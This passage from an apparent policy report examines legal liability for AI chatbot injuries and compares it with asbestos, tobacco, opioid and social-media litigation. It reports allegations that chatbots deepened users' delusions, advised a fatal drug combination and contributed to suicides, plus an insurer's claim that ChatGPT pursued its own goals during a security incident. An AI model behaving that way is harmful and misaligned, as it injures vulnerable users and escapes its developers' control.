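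Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year whatever it wrote, and that a bad design raises the risk by a fifth. Then 12,000 die, and the design is responsible for 2,000 of the deaths. For any one family, the statistical chance that the design made the difference is 2,000 in 12,000, or about 17%. That is below the 50% a family must exceed, so statistics alone would not prove any family's case, even though the design caused 2,000 deaths. In general, the chance is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk with the design divided by the risk without it, and it passes 50% only if the design more than doubles the risk.

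Each family therefore needs evidence about its own relative, and the chat log provides it. A log records the exact words and times, whereas patients suing a drug maker must often reconstruct years of use from memory and medical records. Courts can also get logs quickly. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI only days to hand over an alleged stalker's chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Experts could in principle rerun a conversation on a version of the model with the missing safeguard added to see what it would have written, but not how the user would have responded.

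The logs also help defendants. OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and also argues that he misused the service, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Google points out in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had identified itself as an AI. A log can also show that a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

Plaintiffs should be able to reuse some of their proof because all users share a single design. The order coordinating the California cases found common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Experts need to establish only once whether constant agreement can deepen a delusion. What the design did to a particular user remains a separate question, and even one set of chats can raise separate causation questions for two deaths. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg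 allowed the federal suit over the Connecticut killing to proceed, partly because whether ChatGPT caused Suzanne Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's, as Courthouse News reported.

Claims over suicides and crimes face a further difficulty, because courts traditionally regarded both as independent acts that break the causal chain between a careless defendant and the death. Courts made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had charge of the person, as a hospital does, or could foresee the act. In 1976 California's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. No court appears to have extended that duty to an AI developer. OpenAI claimed ignorance in the Florida State case, but that claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where it had already closed the killer's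 account.

Still, juries can find causation where an injury has many possible sources. The jury that ruled against Instagram and YouTube in March found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. Causation is even easier to prove when the injury has a physical mechanism. In May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old student sued over his accidental overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the combination of drugs that killed him, according to Mealey's Artificial Intelligence. A toxicology report and the chat log could prove most of that allegation.

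Legislatures can relax the requirement too. A suit filed on 4 November for a 13-year-old Gemini user includes a claim under California's new companion chatbot law, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). That law lets an injured user recover at least $1,000 per violation. The user must show some injury from the violation, but not a loss of any particular size, which makes small claims worth bringing in bulk.

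For these reasons, causation probably limits the size of an AI mass tort more than any other defence. A ruling for plaintiffs on product status or Section 230 would remove that barrier for all of them, but the number who could then win would depend on how many logs contain something as specific as a dose or a method.

### Arbitration and terms of service

Arbitration is a private hearing before a paid decision-maker, without a jury. OpenAI's US consumer terms have included an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver since 2023, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses. If the arbitration clause applied to injury claims, those claims would produce no bellwether verdicts and little public evidence for other claimants to use.

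The clause is much easier to enforce against some claimants than others. It is easiest to enforce against an adult who clicked "accept" and later suffered a delusion. Minors can usually repudiate their contracts, and the victims of a shooting never agreed to the clause. In wrongful death cases, the rule varies by state. California generally treats the claim as belonging to the family, who did not sign, while other states bind the family to what the deceased accepted.

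No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's arbitration clause in a ChatGPT injury case. In the closest decision, a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That ruling leaves open whether OpenAI itself could force users to arbitrate. OpenAI may weaken its position by defending cases in court, since a company that litigates for long enough can lose the right to arbitrate.

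Arbitration could be expensive for AI developers because companies usually pay most of the fees. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which required over $9 million in fees before arbitrators decided any claims.

Developers also argue that their disclaimers protect them from liability. A Georgia judge accepted this argument in the radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit, finding that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But on 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Chicago rejected a similar argument by Google, whose AI search summaries had allegedly stated that an author was serving a life sentence for murder (Mealey's Artificial Intelligence, 2026). Neither ruling settles how a jury would treat a warning that a distressed 15-year-old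 had seen many times.

### Which other companies plaintiffs can reach

If a developer cannot pay, the value of the claims depends on who else must pay. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 text, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into a product and that work caused the defect. Conway applied this idea to Google, whose alleged involvement supported the theory that it had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into Character.AI, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google denied having designed or managed any part of the app.

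She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided Character.AI by supplying cloud computing. This was a bolder step, because the US Supreme Court had held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that a company does not aid terrorists merely by running a service that anyone, including them, can use. Conway said that case was different because access to Google's services was restricted. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, doubted that the inference about Google's knowledge would survive, because a judge at that stage cannot consider evidence of later corrections. A cloud provider looks fairly safe if it only rents out servers, has no part in the model and has not been warned of its dangers.

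Investors are even better protected, because shareholders can normally lose only what they put in, unless they took part in the wrongful conduct themselves. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, is a defendant in many of the California cases, which could soon double in number to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). To collect from Microsoft, plaintiffs will have to prove that it took part in the wrongful conduct.

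Businesses that put a model into their own products are more exposed. Strict liability can apply to every commercial seller in the supply chain, though many states exempt a retailer that played no part in the design. Courts may also hold a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. A large award against a hospital or a bank would spread the cost well beyond AI developers and their insurers.

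Developers of autonomous agents may try to shift responsibility to users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when a shopper uses Perplexity's AI assistant on Amazon's website, the shopper, not Perplexity, is accessing the site, though the judges stressed the limits of their ruling (Mealey's Artificial Intelligence, 2026). By contrast, an insurer in another case argues that ChatGPT is not merely a tool, because OpenAI's own account of a security incident shows it pursuing its own goals.

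Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest defendants for plaintiffs. The publisher usually has no chat log, and other people may have removed the model's safeguards. If the publisher gave the model away, a court may doubt that it was a commercial seller. Ordinary negligence could still apply to a careless release, but no American court appears to have tested this.

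### The European Union's new directive

EU legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether users download it or access it through the cloud. Claimants can be compensated for medically recognised psychological harm, and companies cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the product, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for it.

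Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a claimant who shows that the case is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

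If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. They should help most with injuries whose cause lies inside the model. In a suicide case, the family would still face questions about other possible causes in the person's life, and it is unclear whether judges will consider suicide a typical result of a flattering chatbot.

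Even so, Europe is unlikely to produce claims on the American scale. Judges, not juries, set damages in nearly all such cases, most countries do not award punitive damages, and the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. Many countries restrict the no-win, no-fee arrangements that let American lawyers sign up thousands of clients. Public health systems pay most medical bills, and compensation for grief is small. German courts use about €10,000 per bereaved relative as a guide. Since 2023, EU countries have had to let approved consumer bodies sue on behalf of groups, including over defective products, but most require each injured person to opt in. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out.

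## What did asbestos litigation do to companies, insurers and the economy?

Asbestos litigation has come closer to causing a systemic shock than any other mass tort. For much of the twentieth century, American companies put asbestos, a cheap, strong and heat-resistant mineral, into insulation, cement, brakes and ships. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), by Carroll and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports that the dangers were known by the Second World War, but that many manufacturers did not warn or protect workers. Large-scale litigation followed a 1973 ruling, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, in which a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn. According to the economist Michelle White, the resulting claims involve more plaintiffs, more defendants and higher costs than any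 other injury litigation in American history.

RAND estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. Claimants kept $30 billion, or 42%. Their lawyers and expenses took $19 billion, and the remaining $21 billion went to the legal costs of defendants and insurers, who also sued one another.

The United States has no national registry of asbestos claims, so later totals cover only parts of the cost (the consultancy KCIC, 2026). The rating agency AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (2025) puts the eventual net cost to US insurers at $100 billion. Its figures imply that insurers had paid a little over $80 billion by the end of 2024. Plaintiffs still file more than 3,500 new cases a year, according to the actuarial firm Milliman, many of them over talc in baby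 powder and cosmetics. *Snapshot of Recent Trends in Asbestos Litigation* (Stern and Wang, 2025) found that the average cost of resolving a claim rose by 191% between 2017 and 2024. Total spending fell in 2024, probably because companies resolved fewer claims.

### A slow disease and old insurance policies

Asbestos diseases typically appear about 40 years after exposure. A company that stopped using asbestos in 1975 could therefore expect new claims in 2015, and nothing it did after 1975 could prevent those injuries. Nobody knew how many claims there would be. In 1982 respected analysts thought the future cost might reach $38 billion. By 2001 two actuarial firms projected totals of $200 billion and $265 billion, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2007) was still citing that range.

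Companies' liability insurance spread this delayed cost to insurers. Liability insurers sell two main kinds of policy. An occurrence-based policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, whenever the victim sues. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, usually only if the cause arose after an agreed date. Most of the policies behind the asbestos claims were occurrence-based, so an insurer could still have to pay in 1995 on a policy from 1955, long after it could no longer raise the price or cancel the policy.

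Many of these policies also had no effective limit on total payments. They typically capped payments per occurrence and, for injuries from products, per year. But claims over a company's work, such as installing insulation, often fell outside the yearly cap. If a court then counted each worker's exposure as a separate occurrence, the insurer could owe up to the per-occurrence cap for every worker.

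Court rulings made more of these policies pay. *The Lloyd's Litigation* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes American decisions under which any insurer that had covered a company at any time during a plaintiff's exposure could be liable. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer buys $1 million of cover every year from 1950 to 1969, and a group of workers breathes its dust throughout. If the injury is assigned to every year of exposure instead of a single year, all twenty policies apply rather than one, and the available cover rises from $1 million to $20 million.

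This helped both victims and manufacturers, at the expense of insurers that had never charged for the risk. Insurers had paid more than half of the $54 billion spent by 2000, according to earlier RAND figures cited in *The Impact of Asbestos Liabilities on Workers in Bankrupt Firms* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002). In 1986 insurers added an overall yearly limit and a claims-made version to the standard American liability policy, and asbestos exclusions spread at about the same time, but none of these changes applied to policies they had already sold.

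### From manufacturers to peripheral defendants

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. A filing halts suits against the company, so plaintiffs' lawyers pressed the remaining defendants harder and looked for new ones. In many states defendants were also jointly and severally liable, meaning a claimant could collect the whole award from any one of them. Stiglitz and colleagues give the example of a man who wins $500,000 from two companies that owe half each. If one goes bankrupt before paying, the other may owe the full $500,000, which brings it closer to bankruptcy.

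Claimants had sued about 300 companies by 1983. By 2002 they had sued at least 8,400, spread across 75 of the 83 industries in the official statistics of the time. A typical claimant named about 20 defendants in the early 1980s, a number that rose to 60 or 70 by the mid-1990s. Over roughly the same period, the share of the cost that fell on companies outside the traditional asbestos industries rose from about a quarter to about 60%. Some of these companies had never made or sold asbestos insulation but had asbestos in their products or buildings.

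The growth in claims came mainly from people who were not seriously ill. Claims without cancer rose from roughly 80% of new claims in the 1980s to more than 90% by the late 1990s, and RAND found some evidence that most of these claimants were not yet impaired. In many states, the time limit for suing began to run once a scan showed changes around the lungs, so even people who felt well had a reason to sue. Lawyers and courts had also learned to handle claims in bulk, which made even small claims worth filing.

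Defendants and leading plaintiffs' lawyers tried to stop the spread of litigation with class settlements that would bind future claimants. The US Supreme Court rejected one such deal in 1997 and another in 1999. Claims and bankruptcies then surged. RAND counted 36 asbestos defendants that filed for bankruptcy before 2000 and at least 37 that did so between January 2000 and the summer of 2004. Asbestos was not necessarily the only cause, since many of these companies also faced foreign competition, weak markets or poor management. By 2011 the total number of bankruptcies had reached about 100, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

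Peripheral companies still spend money on these suits. Milliman estimates that plaintiffs name defendants at least 250,000 times a year, or about 70 times per case. Between 60% and 80% of those claims may end in dismissal, but each defendant must first research its history and answer the complaint.

### Bankruptcy trusts

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy because of the asbestos claims it expected, while it could still pay its debts. Its reorganisation became the model for section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1994. Under this section, a company sets up a trust and gives it cash, insurance rights and shares in the reorganised business. At least 75% of the asbestos claimants who vote must approve the plan, and the court appoints a representative for people who have not yet fallen ill. The court then issues a channelling injunction, which sends all present and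 future asbestos claims to the trust so that the company can keep operating without them.

An asbestos trust has to make its money last for decades without knowing how many people will apply. It gives each type of claim a value and pays a percentage of it. The Manville trust received more than $3 billion in assets, including 80% of the company's shares, to cover an expected liability of about $2 billion. It started paying claims at full value in 1988, but within two years it had spent so much that a judge stopped all but the most urgent payments. It resumed payments in 1995 at 10% of value and cut this to 5% in 2001. The original plan had allowed for 50,000 to 100,000 future claims, but by then consultants were predicting at least 1.5 million more.

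A trust that pays 5% of a claim's value pays $5,000 on a $100,000 claim. The claimant can also apply to other trusts and sue companies that are still solvent, so the total may be much higher. Even so, if a trust's forecast is wrong and it runs short, claimants bear the shortfall, usually without help from the reorganised company. Another drawback is that the voting rule gives the most power over a plan to the law firms with the most clients, which RAND thought might have encouraged firms to sign up people with less serious claims. GAO reported that companies had nevertheless set up 60 trusts by 2011, with about $37 billion in total assets.

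### Jobs in the bankrupt companies

Stiglitz and colleagues counted 61 bankrupt companies, which had employed about 205,000 people in the year before they filed. For 31 of these companies, the researchers compared the change in employment over the five years before bankruptcy with the change at other companies in the same industry. These companies had lost about 52,000 more jobs than they would have if their employment had changed at the same rate as their industries'. Allowing for companies without data raised the estimate to about 60,000.

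Each displaced worker would lose an average of $25,000 to $50,000 in wages over a career, through unemployment and lower pay in the next job. Workers also lost savings, because many held their employer's shares in their pension accounts. The average loss was about $8,300, or a quarter of the account. Dunbar (2003) testified to the US Senate that a plant closing could also hurt local property owners and taxpayers.

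The job figure probably overstates the losses caused by asbestos litigation. When a company shrank faster than its industry, the study attributes the whole difference to asbestos, but companies heading for bankruptcy usually shrink. One of its examples is the 4,200 job cuts that the car-parts maker Federal-Mogul announced in April 1998, in a statement about charges for acquisitions and restructuring. The study also leaves out defendants that stayed solvent but invested less, which lowers its figure. An earlier RAND estimate included those companies and put the jobs not created by 2000 at up to 128,000, about 0.1% of US employment.

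Stiglitz and colleagues concluded that the asbestos bankruptcies were unlikely to have substantial macroeconomic effects. The American Insurance Association, whose members were paying many of the claims, commissioned their study. The conclusion is more credible because it did not help the association's case for reform.

### The crisis at Lloyd's of London

Lloyd's of London came closer to collapse than any other large institution exposed to asbestos. It is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks. Until the 1990s the investors were individuals known as Names. Each Name was liable for only their own share of a syndicate's losses, but that liability was unlimited, so a Name could lose everything they owned.

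Asbestos claims reached the Names through a routine called reinsurance to close. A syndicate legally lasted one year. After two more years, it paid the next year's syndicate a premium to take over any remaining claims, and that syndicate later passed them on in the same way. MacKenzie explains that the premiums for taking over asbestos claims were negligible because nobody had foreseen those claims. Someone who joined in 1980 could inherit policies from the 1950s, and some Names became liable for losses that had occurred before they were born.

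Once underwriters understood their asbestos liabilities, they could not agree on a price for passing them on. If no one would take on a syndicate year's liabilities, that year stayed open, and its Names could not leave until the last claim was settled, perhaps 50 years later. Bell's thesis on the London reinsurance market reports that 103 syndicates had 162 open years between them when the 1989 accounts were due to close. *Introduction to Lloyd's*, a guide by Britain's tax authority, HMRC, notes that Lloyd's 1993 business plan listed this problem among the main threats to the market's survival.

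A run of catastrophes hit Lloyd's at the same time as the asbestos losses. Its syndicates reinsured their very large losses with other syndicates and London companies, which bought similar protection from one another. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in July 1988, claims passed repeatedly among this small group of reinsurers, in what was known as the spiral, until they added up to about ten times the original loss. The spiral did not change the amount finally due, but it left that amount with the reinsurers whose own protection ran out first. It mainly concentrated losses from storms and accidents, whereas asbestos losses passed from one year's Names to the next.

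Together, the two problems took the market from a profit of £509 million for 1987 to a loss of £549 million for 1988. Losses peaked at £2.3 billion for 1990 and totalled £8 billion over the five years to 1992. About 4,000 Names went bankrupt, and by 1993 roughly half of all Names were suing the agents and underwriters who had managed their money. At the end of 1994 the market as a whole still had £27.7 billion of assets against £21.1 billion of liabilities. But regulators required every individual Name to be solvent, and the Central Fund, which covered those who were not, fell from £800 million in 1993 to £21 million in 1995.

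Lloyd's survived by separating the old claims from the new business. On 3 September 1996, Equitas, a new reinsurance company with £14.7 billion, took over nearly all liabilities from 1992 and earlier. New investors, who could now join with limited liability, did not inherit the old claims. Existing Names paid a final premium and gave up their lawsuits, and in return Lloyd's, its agents and brokers, the auditors and their insurers contributed to the cost. About 95% of Names accepted. One American who refused to pay was still running his electronics company at 80 after losing about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *American Investors in Lloyd's Of London Sue Over Losses*.

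Equitas was also at risk. Asbestos, pollution and health claims made up 65% of its outstanding claims in March 2000, and its chief executive warned that rising asbestos claims could exhaust its reserves, the legal information service i-law reported. The uncertainty eased in 2007, when National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, took over the liabilities and provided up to $7 billion of further cover.

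### Was asbestos a systemic shock?

The losses ruined many companies but were small relative to the US economy. The $70 billion spent by the end of 2002 was less than 1% of that year's output, and defendants and insurers had spread it over about three decades. For insurers, the expected $100 billion is less than a tenth of the $1.13 trillion by which US property and casualty insurers' assets exceeded their liabilities in 2025, according to Verisk. But that comparison understates the burden on insurers at the time, because the industry was much smaller when the claims were growing fastest.

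The damage from asbestos litigation was contained mainly because the costs were spread over decades. RAND estimates that claimants received about $350 million in total through 1982 and about $7 billion in 2002 alone. In 1994, according to KCIC, insurers had paid or reserved only 33% of what AM Best expected asbestos and pollution to cost them. By the end of 2024, they had paid or reserved 97%. Insurers funded the increase from three decades of income, and many would have struggled to recognise the whole cost in 1994.

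The losses were also spread across shareholders, insurers in several countries, workers, and claimants who received a few cents on the dollar. Shares in companies that went bankrupt from 1998 onwards lost 92% of their value between 1995 and 2002, while shares in other companies in the same industries gained 87%. The burden was more concentrated among insurers, with thirty groups making 96% of the industry's asbestos and pollution payments in 2024, according to AM Best. But asbestos never set off a run like the one on mortgage lenders' funding in 2007 and 2008, because most of an insurer's creditors are policyholders, who cannot demand money before a claim falls due.

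Lloyd's had much less protection. Its members were closely connected, their personal wealth was at stake, and each syndicate had to put a price on the old claims every year. Bell reports that London's catastrophe reinsurance cost 1,000% more in 1991 than in 1988. A rise that steep counts as a disruption of a financial service, but catastrophes caused most of it, and the disruption did no obvious serious harm to the wider economy. On this evidence, asbestos caused a severe crisis in one insurance market and scores of bankruptcies, but not a systemic shock.

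### How AI claims compare

Claims against AI developers could multiply for some of the same reasons, since users of one chatbot can share evidence about its design. People with little or no impairment came to file most asbestos claims, which suggests that the number of serious injuries is a poor guide to the number of claims. Claims over distress or delusions could grow in the same way if developers began to settle them in bulk and courts did not require a physical injury.

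Lawsuits could also spread to peripheral defendants again. Plaintiffs already sue Microsoft and Google over chatbots that other companies run. If one of those companies could not pay judgments against it, lawyers would have more reason to pursue the hospitals, banks and retailers that had built its models into their services. Joint liability would contribute less to this spread than it did with asbestos, because most states have restricted it. California, for example, generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a relative's companionship.

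AI injuries differ most from asbestos diseases in how soon they appear. The first Tumbler Ridge families sued about two months after the shooting. States commonly give an injured adult two or three years to sue, so a developer that fixed a dangerous model today could expect most claims over the old version within a few years. Children often have longer, because the time limit usually does not start until they turn 18. A ten-year-old harmed by a chatbot in 2026 might still sue in 2036. Claims could arrive even later if early use of chatbots caused psychological harm that appeared only in adulthood, but that is speculation.

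Insurers are also less exposed through old policies than they were with asbestos. Technology companies buy much of their liability cover on a claims-made basis, and modern policies usually cap the yearly total. Insurers can decline to renew a policy or, as some now do, exclude AI from it. But most other businesses still hold occurrence-based policies for general liability. A retailer that added a chatbot to its website in 2024 may therefore have cover for injuries from that year, even if neither the retailer nor its insurer thought about AI when they signed. Losses that insurers don't cover stay with the developer or the injured person.

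After Johns-Manville failed, asbestos claimants could still seek compensation from thousands of companies in dozens of industries. People suing AI developers would have fewer alternatives if one failed, because only a handful of companies train the leading chatbots, and OpenAI alone faces most of the AI injury suits so far. An AI developer also couldn't use section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which applies only to asbestos, so it would need another way to resolve the claims in bankruptcy.

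An AI developer might also get into financial trouble faster than asbestos manufacturers did. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy nine years after *Borel*, over a forecast of future claims. Investors could make a similar forecast about an AI developer within days of a large verdict, and a company that depended on them for new money would be in difficulty before it had paid most of its claimants.

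## How were tobacco, opioid and social media claims kept from spreading?

In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay about three times what asbestos litigation had cost by the end of 2002, and none of them went bankrupt. Opioid claims bankrupted several drug makers but caused no wider financial trouble. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay American states about $17 billion, its shares rose. Most of the money in these settlements goes to governments over many years and comes from the defendants' continuing sales, which gives the governments a reason to keep the defendants in business.

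### The tobacco settlement

In the 1990s, states began suing cigarette makers to recover what public health programmes had spent on smokers' illnesses. Four states settled separately, for about $40 billion over 25 years. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion by 2025, and to keep paying after that for as long as they sold cigarettes. Before adjustments, the annual payment rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018, and the companies owed a further $12.7 billion in the early years.

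The tobacco companies' payments rise with inflation and fall when Americans buy fewer cigarettes, so the companies owe less when they earn less. Each company pays according to its market share and, unlike many asbestos defendants under joint liability, does not have to cover a bankrupt rival's debt.

On the day of the signing, the leading manufacturers raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans bought about 23 billion packs that year, so the increase would bring in roughly $10 billion a year if sales held up, about enough to cover a typical year's payments to all 50 states. Sales fell by only several per cent the following year, because most smokers are addicted.

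All the large manufacturers owed about the same amount per cigarette, so they could all raise prices without losing customers to one another. The states also passed laws requiring companies outside the agreement to put a similar sum per cigarette into escrow, which stopped them from undercutting the companies that had signed. As a result, smokers paid for most of the settlement through higher prices.

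The agreement gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. Some increased that interest by selling bonds backed by the future payments, which gave them cash immediately and passed the risk of a tobacco company going bankrupt to investors.

Individual smokers could still sue, because the agreement settled only governments' claims. But the industry had paid smokers almost nothing for about four decades, because it contested every case and juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. The weakness of private claims therefore helped the companies survive, as did the payment plan.

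### Why a $10 billion judgment did more damage than a $145 billion verdict

In July 2000 a Miami jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages, then a record, to a class of Florida smokers in *Engle v. Liggett*. The companies could not have paid it. Yet tobacco shares moved little on the news, and Philip Morris's shares nearly doubled over the year. Investors had expected an enormous award and thought higher courts would overturn it.

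They also knew that the companies could afford to appeal. A losing defendant usually has to post an appeal bond, which guarantees payment if the appeal fails. Without one, the winner can start seizing assets while the appeal is pending. Two months before the *Engle* verdict, Florida had capped the bond for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million per defendant.

The investors were right. An appeals court threw out the award in 2003. The Florida Supreme Court agreed in 2006, partly because the award would have bankrupted some of the defendants. It also broke up the class, since smokers' medical histories differed too much for a single trial. But it preserved several of the jury's findings, including that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had been negligent. It gave class members a year to file their own suits using those findings, and thousands did. The companies fought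 these cases one at a time for more than a decade and paid the winners out of income. In 2015 three of them settled about 400 of the federal cases for $100 million, or roughly $250,000 per case.

A much smaller award caused an emergency. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris* that the company had misled buyers of "light" cigarettes, and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. He set the appeal bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris said it could not raise that much, might have to file for bankruptcy and might miss a payment of more than $2 billion due to the states in April. Shares of its parent company, Altria, fell sharply, and California postponed a sale of about $2 billion of bonds backed by tobacco payments.

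More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the same company a few years earlier, then asked the judge to reduce the bond. The judge agreed to accept $800 million in cash, paid in instalments, and a $6 billion note for money Altria owed Philip Morris. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment because it found that a federal regulator had allowed the "light" label.

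In *Price*, the states' dependence on Philip Morris helped save the company. That dependence had also created a new way for the loss to spread, because a bankruptcy would have hurt state budgets and holders of tobacco bonds.

Most states have since capped appeal bonds, but some of the caps, including California's, protect only the companies in the tobacco settlement. Many of the suits against OpenAI are pending in California's state courts, where a defendant appealing an ordinary money judgment must generally obtain a commercial bond for one and a half times the award.

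### Why opioid distributors survived and some makers did not

In the opioid litigation, thousands of state, local and tribal governments sued companies that had made, distributed or sold addictive painkillers. In July 2021 the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion over nine years. The pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart later settled for nearly $14 billion combined, and the drug makers Teva and Allergan for more than $6 billion. The amounts depended on how many governments gave up their claims, so those that signed early had a reason to persuade the rest.

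Investors had seen early on that the diversified companies could afford such sums. In August 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, compared with the roughly $17 billion the state had asked for, and the company's shares rose. Oklahoma's highest court later overturned the award.

McKesson's share of the distributors' settlement was nearly $8 billion. The company recorded the cost in advance and reported a large loss, but the payments average about $440 million a year, compared with earnings of about $3.6 billion in the year to March 2023. Opioids were only a small part of what the distributors sold. They also delivered most of the country's other prescription medicines, so the governments suing them had little to gain from putting them out of business.

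Purdue Pharma, Mallinckrodt and Endo had less to pay with. Purdue depended heavily on one opioid, OxyContin, and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Mallinckrodt, which filed in 2020, owed its lenders more than $5 billion, and Endo, which filed in 2022, owed more than $8 billion. Both had other expensive problems, such as Mallinckrodt's dispute with the government over rebates on a different drug. Johnson & Johnson and Teva also made opioids, but they could pay their settlements from sales of many other products.

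An instalment plan can pay claimants far less than promised if the company is weak. Mallinckrodt left bankruptcy in 2022 after promising to pay opioid claimants $1.725 billion over eight years. In 2023 it delayed a payment, filed for bankruptcy again and cut what it still owed them by about $1 billion. They received $700 million, or about 40% of the original promise. Endo's lenders took over its business in 2024, and its opioid claimants received a small fraction of what they had sought.

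Shareholders in both companies lost their investment, and lenders lost part of theirs. These losses did not threaten the financial system, because the two companies together had borrowed less than $15 billion.

Members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade before its bankruptcy. They offered to return up to $6 billion over several years if the bankruptcy court barred everyone from suing them over opioids, including people who had not agreed to the deal. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court can discharge the bankrupt company's debts but cannot free other people from claims without the claimants' consent. The dissenting justices warned that the ruling would cost victims money.

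The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the Purdue Pharma bankruptcy did not prevent a settlement in the short run, because the Sackler family raised its offer. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan, worth about $7.4 billion, under which claimants who do not release the Sacklers can still sue them. But the ruling makes future settlements harder to complete. If an AI developer went bankrupt, a wealthy investor such as Microsoft could not get complete protection from injury suits just by paying into the bankruptcy plan. It would have to persuade claimants to release it, and those who refused could still sue. Congress has allowed protection without claimants' consent only in asbestos cases.

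### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with most of the states on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying the first part of a case that 29 states had filed together in 2023. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, hiding the danger and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Meta denied wrongdoing.

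News reports put the total anywhere from $16.7 billion to $18 billion because they counted different parts of the deal. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) drew most of the parts from a court filing and the Texas figure from Meta:

| Part of the deal | Maximum payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit on trial in Oakland | $16.68 billion | $16.68 billion |
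| Other privacy claims | $459 million | $17.14 billion |
| Legal fees | $75 million | $17.21 billion |
| Separate agreement with Texas | $1 billion | $18.21 billion |

The lowest published figure for Meta's settlement, up to $16.68 billion in Stanciuc's *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (2026), covers only the lawsuit on trial. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gives $17.1 billion in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), which matches the total without legal fees. PPC Land added up the amounts in the exhibits to the judgment and got $17.2 billion in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The $18 billion figure includes Texas.

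The number of states varies for similar reasons. The 29 states had sued together, but more joined the settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta (2026) counted 52, apparently because it included Texas. Florida and New Mexico are the only states in neither agreement.

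Meta owes about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and make matching payments, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Minnesota, for example, will receive between $214 million and $307 million.

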